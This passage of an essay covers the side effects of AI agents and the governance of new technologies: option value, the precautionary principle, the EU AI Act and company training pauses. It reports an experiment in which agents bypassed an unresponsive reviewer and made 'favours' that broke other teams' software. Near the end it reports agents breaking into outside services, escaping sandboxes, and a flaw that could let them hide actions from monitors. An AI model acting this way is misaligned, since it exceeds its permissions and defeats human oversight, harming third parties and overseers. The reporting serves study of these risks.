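In these tests the agent mostly risks harming its own user or the people it deals with directly. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) examines externalities, or harm to people who take no part in the exchange. Two agents, Alice and Bob, work on separate tasks in a shared codebase, and each may edit only its own files. Alice must ask a reviewer for any change to Bob's files, and the reviewer rejects changes that would harm other teams. After two tasks, the reviewer stops responding.

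Nobody tells Bob to help Alice or rewards him for it, but he often makes the change for her. Choudhury and colleagues call this a favour. Bob has permission to make the change, but doing so bypasses the review. Some tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks software belonging to an absent team. For example, Alice's program needs to handle 1,000 items at a time, but a shared setting limits every program to 100. Bob can raise the limit for everyone, which causes trouble elsewhere, or add a separate setting for Alice. Every trap has a harmless alternative like this, but the tests the agents can run don't reveal the danger of the obvious change.

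Across four models, agents did at least one favour in 58.8% of runs, and 43.7% of the favours on trap tasks did harm. Claude Sonnet 5.5 usually found the harmless alternative, and at most 1.4% of its favours on trap tasks did harm. For the other three models, the share ranged from 25% to about 75%.

Choudhury and colleagues then tried to reduce the harm with one model, GPT-6 Luna, on 200 trap tasks. In one condition, both agents lost 10 points for each failed test of the absent teams' software. This cut the share of favours that did harm from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the share of tasks with a favour from 77.5% to 70.5%. In two other conditions, the agents lost no points but received a report on what had broken before they started the next task. The share of favours that did harm fell to 25.5% with a simple report that listed the failures and the files responsible, and to 20.7% with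 a more detailed one that identified the exact change. Favours became more common with both reports, at 82.5% and 87.0% of tasks respectively.

These percentages correspond to the following numbers of favours:

| Condition | Harmful favours | Harmless favours | Tasks without a favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68 | 87 | 45 |
| Penalty for harm | 34 | 107 | 59 |
| Simpler report | 42 | 123 | 35 |
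| Detailed report | 36 | 138 | 26 |

The penalty and the detailed report prevented about the same amount of harm, but agents who got the report did 31 more harmless favours. The penalty sometimes discouraged help that would have been fine. In one task, Bob had originally made a harmless change for Alice, but under the penalty he only endorsed her proposal and left the change to the absent reviewer. An impact penalty with too high a weight has the same drawback. The comparison with the report is imperfect, though, because agents in the penalty condition were also told how many points they had lost for their earlier changes.

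Stricter rules had mixed results. When Choudhury and colleagues told agents to send requests only to the reviewer, Bob still saw the requests in a shared channel and did favours in 61% of tasks, down from 86% without the rule. The share that did harm hardly changed. When they told agents to make only the changes their own tasks required, Bob did no favours, but Alice completed none of her tasks. In a smaller test where the reviewer kept responding, Bob did no favours and Alice passed 93% of her tasks, up from 54%. A reviewer who can be reached may therefore do more good than a more cautious agent, at least if the reviewer is always right, as this one was.

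### Effects that nobody has listed

In all of these tests, somebody decided beforehand which effects would count. Kovalenko and Redchych labelled every tool, and Choudhury and colleagues wrote tests for the absent teams' software. This is reasonable for deleted files and double payments, which people have understood for a long time. But the designers of impact measures wanted to avoid listing effects in advance because nobody can complete such a list.

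An agent that followed all of EffectWorld's rules could still have caused the trouble on Freelancer.com. Sending a job application counts as destructive because it reaches another person, so the agent would show the worker the letter and wait for approval. The worker would approve a good letter, and everyone else's letters would not affect either the label or the approval.

Asking users for confirmation may also become less useful as agents do it more often. EffectWorld's simulated user approves every proposal it recognises, even one to delete the wrong meeting. Real users are presumably more careful at first, but the programmers who had to review twice as many changes approved most of the extra ones without comment.

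Feedback is more promising for social effects, because once somebody measures a harm, agents can respond to it even if nobody predicted it. In the favours experiment, the reports arrived before the next task, and an automatic check could trace each failure to a particular change. But on Freelancer.com, economists needed months of data on millions of bids to detect the effect, and no single letter caused it.

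## Caution by companies and governments

Some harms show up only in months of data on a whole market. No single agent can respond to these, but companies and governments can if they are still able to change the technology when they see the data. David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, thought they usually are not. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know enough about its social effects to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

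Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could predict the air pollution or the effects on social life. Today the effects are plain, but cars are hard to change because so much else depends on them. More research before launch would only partly help. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many effects become visible only after people use a technology on a large scale and build it into the economy.

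Both halves of the dilemma have exceptions. Experts recognised the danger of leaded petrol early, and governments managed to phase out CFCs late.

### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He recommended decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can find a mistake quickly and cheaply and fix it before it does much damage. Genus and Stirling list some of his methods, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. For example, if a town buys twenty small generators and the model turns out to be bad, it can replace them one at a time, which it couldn't do with a single large power station.

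Collingridge accepted that flexibility usually costs more. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) objects that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some prediction. In 1908, for example, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring air pollution from cars, because they didn't foresee the pollution. The mistakes that flexibility guards against might also turn out to be trivial, and when a problem is urgent, as with the search for an AIDS cure, a less flexible approach may be more reasonable. He adds that people are rarely completely ignorant. The effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast in 1990 than those of cars had been in 1908. He suggests developing several alternatives while knowledge is scarce, and making sure that some of them are easy to correct.

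Software seems well suited to Collingridge's remedy because a company can go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But this doesn't undo what people did in the meantime. If Freelancer.com removed its letter-writing tool, applicants could still use chatbots, and employers might not trust letters again.

### The value of waiting

Economists have worked out how much it is worth paying to keep an option open. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land. If people will learn more about the consequences later, waiting has a value that ordinary cost-benefit comparisons leave out. Economists call this quasi-option value. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, defines it as the value of the information people gain by delaying an irreversible commitment.

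Suppose a company is considering releasing a product that has an 80% chance of being benign, which would be worth 10 units to society. Otherwise it is harmful and would cost 30. Waiting costs 2 and reveals which it is, so a company that waits releases the product only if it is benign. The expected values are:

release now = 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2

wait = 0.8 × 10 − 2 = 6

Releasing now has a positive expected value, so a company that asked only whether the benefits exceeded the harms would release now and miss the extra 4 units from waiting. But if people could catch and reverse the harm, reducing it to 5 units, releasing now would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7 units, which is more than waiting would be worth.

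As long as releasing now is better than never releasing, waiting is the better choice when

chance of harm × size of harm > cost of waiting

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, shows that the value of the information is never negative and doesn't depend on a dislike of risk, so even a decision-maker who cares only about the average result should count it. An irreversible action can still be right. In the example, releasing now would be right if the loss from waiting were more than 6.

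Waiting helps only if it produces information. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) distinguishes cases where people can learn without acting from cases where they can't. Biologists can study the medicinal uses of a forest's plants while the forest stands, but an oil company has to drill some wells to find out whether there is oil under the sea. When people can learn only by acting, the case for some action is stronger, and the right amount depends on how small a trial can be and still give the answer.

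The table gives the results for the same product under different assumptions.

| Harm | What waiting reveals | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent, costs 30 | The harm, for certain | 2 | 6 |
| Reversible, costs 5 | The harm, for certain | 7 | 6 |
| Permanent, costs 30 | The harm, half the time | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent, costs 30 | Nothing | 2 | 0 |

When a harm would be permanent, waiting is worthwhile only if it has more than a one in three chance of revealing the harm. Laboratory tests before release can show whether a model can break into computers, but they can't show how employers will respond to millions of machine-written letters. A trial on 1% of users would put 0.3 units at risk instead of 30, but it may not reveal an effect that appears only when nearly everyone uses the product.

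### Precaution and its critics

The precautionary principle has weaker and stronger versions. Governments adopted a weaker version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. Supporters of a stronger version want the innovator to show that a product is safe, rather than the public to show that it is harmful.

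There is a good case for making companies show that a product is safe before they sell it. The maker knows the product best, profits from it and can pay for the tests, while the people it harms may never have agreed to the risk. If the public has to prove harm, the maker also has a reason not to look for any. In 1960 an American company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it because the evidence of safety was too weak. When she first refused, nobody had connected the drug with birth defects. In the countries that allowed it, about 10,000 babies were born with severe malformations. Requiring evidence of safety protected people from a harm that Kelsey had not predicted, which few other methods can do.

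The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that people learn what is dangerous mainly by trying things. A rule that demands proof of safety beforehand prevents the trials that would provide the proof. He also thought economic growth makes people safer, because richer societies can afford better medicine and sturdier buildings, so a rule that slows growth causes deaths that nobody counts.

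The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle gives no guidance. Allowing a new product and banning it both carry risks, so a regulator who applied the principle consistently would have to forbid both. In his view the principle seems useful only because people notice some risks and ignore others. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, for example, Germany decided to close its nuclear power stations early as a precaution. In 2019 the economist Stephen Jarvis and colleagues used a model to estimate that air pollution from the coal burned in their place was killing about 1,100 additional people a year.

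Sunstein supports a narrower precautionary principle for catastrophic risks, and he accepts that it can be worth paying to avoid irreversible harm while people learn more, which is close to Arrow and Fisher's argument. Hansen and Tickner's low count of false alarms doesn't refute the critics of precaution, since it leaves out products that nobody developed.

### Resilience instead of prediction

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply a similar view to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. American factories took nearly 40 years to gain much from electricity because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5%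 of working hours. If AI spreads slowly, people have time to notice problems and adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can give a well-founded probability of an AI catastrophe, because there are no similar past events to count and no precise models. They therefore recommend resilience, the capacity to deal with harm, and especially measures that would help whatever happens. These include early warning systems, compulsory reports of failures, legal protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They worry most about harms from people using AI for their own ends, such as greater inequality, lost trust and a weaker free press. This worry is close to the concern about accumulation, route (c).

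Some writers oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can have powerful AI. Such limits could leave many products dependent on a few models, so that one flaw would affect them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Their paper *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of encryption software, whose export the US government once restricted because it might help criminals. The courts and later administrations removed the restrictions, and encryption now makes online banking possible.

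The argument from slow adoption is weaker for side effects than for economic benefits. A factory has to reorganise before it gains from a new technology, but employers could learn less from cover letters within months of AI making them free, and nobody had to reorganise first. ChatGPT also took only about four years to reach its present audience. Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede this in their 2026 essay, saying that attackers don't need to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

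They also expected the risks to come mainly from using AI rather than developing it. But the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents happened during testing, and OpenAI traced it to a research model it had not intended to release. Slow adoption does not protect against that kind of accident, although better-defended systems might.

A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss new work, says that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes the technology normal. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves admit that resilience requires many public bodies to work together, which the American government does badly.

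*Radical Optionality* starts from a more dramatic view of AI but also recommends preparing for many outcomes. It describes a real possibility that within ten years AI will change society as much as the industrial revolution did, with profound uncertainty about the benefits and risks. It therefore recommends that governments concentrate on keeping their options open. People who disagree about how powerful AI will become can still agree on measures such as incident reports and expert staff, which cost little if the danger never comes.

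### Reversibility, speed and who pays

Many of these disagreements arise because people have different harms in mind. In the product release example, waiting is better if the harm is greater than 10, and releasing now is better if it is less. Supporters of precaution tend to think of harms that nobody can undo, such as lead damage to children's brains, while Wildavsky, Narayanan and Kapoor tend to think of harms that people can repair, such as the damage from a computer worm.

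A repairable harm can become permanent if it spreads too fast. Suppose the effort needed to repair a harm doubles every three months as more people come to rely on the product, and after three months it outweighs the benefit of releasing the product early. If people take longer than that to notice and correct the harm, waiting would have been better. Resilience therefore depends on how quickly people detect the problem, and flattery in a chatbot is much easier to detect than a slow loss of skill.

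The people who decide also rarely bear all the costs. Suppose the company gets half of the benefit, pays a tenth of the harm and bears half the cost of waiting. For the company, the values are:

release now = 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 3.4

wait = 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3

The company releases the product, although waiting would be three times as good for society. If it feared losing customers to a competitor, waiting would cost it even more. A regulator can make the opposite mistake and wait too long, because the public will blame an official who approves a harmful drug, while patients who die waiting for a good one seldom know that approval would have saved them. Putting the burden of proof on the innovator therefore corrects the company's bias toward early release but worsens the regulator's bias toward delay.

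### Assessing effects before and after release

The US Congress created an Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study the effects of new technologies. The office produced about 750 reports before Congress stopped funding it in 1995. In 1982 it concluded that electronic messages would probably make the volume of American mail peak within ten years, but the volume didn't peak until 2006. Critics complained that the reports often came too late to affect votes, and nobody seems to have checked all of the office's forecasts for accuracy. Several European parliaments still have similar offices. Such offices look directly for effects on society, but they can only advise.

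Companies often release a product in stages, which is a practical form of Collingridge's remedy. In February 2019 OpenAI released only the smallest version of its language model GPT-2, because it feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions over the next nine months while looking for misuse, and published the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of it. A staged release can reveal faults and misuse by early users, but it reveals much less about effects on markets or politics, because the early users are few and scattered. A company could learn more by releasing a product to nearly everyone in some regions first, an approach like that of the French job trial, but this would delay sales elsewhere.

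The EU has the broadest legal powers. Its AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which people can use for many tasks. Developers of the most capable ones must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, which the Act defines to include reasonably foreseeable negative effects on society as a whole. The Act allows the European Commission to demand information, test models, fine developers and, if necessary, order a model off the market. As passed, it let the Commission use these powers from August 2026.

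The rules are more specific about dangerous capabilities than about social effects. The EU's code of practice for these developers, published in 2025, names four risks that they must always examine: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation. Only harmful manipulation is mainly a social risk, and developers have more freedom in how they look for other social effects.

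Developers must also report serious incidents, such as deaths or major disruption to infrastructure. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that incidents like the one in July could go unreported unless regulators interpret the law with its purpose in mind. Gradual effects, such as a slow fall in the value of cover letters, are even less likely to be reported because they don't occur on a particular date. The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to requiring a search for such effects, since the largest online platforms must assess their effects on elections and public debate every year and give approved researchers access to data.

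### Pledges and pauses

Some AI companies have promised to stop if their systems become too dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it weakened this pledge and, according to Semafor and the newsletter Transformer, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One company's pause does little good if a less careful rival takes its place. But a company's interests are also furthest from society's when it faces competition, so the new policy removes the promise in the situation where it would have mattered most.

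That summer, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a kind of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI said it did so partly because of the July break-in, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports affected the company Hugging Face and four other services. It also cited early signs that a coming model, Astra, might have critical abilities in cyberattacks. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* says that other research, training and products continued.

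During the pause, OpenAI extended its monitoring. Automated detectors now inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. These look for unauthorised access, stolen data, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

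Anthropic also paused some training that summer (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face*). On 31 August, the company said it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

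OpenAI paused training again on 20 September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had its own agents try to escape their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and ways to reach the internet, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its safeguards for released products, but the two groups had not verified this.

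These pauses are good examples of the value of waiting. They were short, and in September OpenAI found flaws that an agent might otherwise have exploited. The company has said that it will slow or stop development again if it can't make a system safe enough, though it alone judges whether a system is safe enough.

But all the reported reasons for the pauses concerned security or misbehaving models, and the new monitoring covers the same problems. It would not flag an agent that wrote excellent cover letters for everyone who asked, and 11 days of testing could not have shown how such letters affect a job market. Researchers could use a longer pause to study the models people already have, but they would need access to the companies' data and enough time for slow effects to appear.
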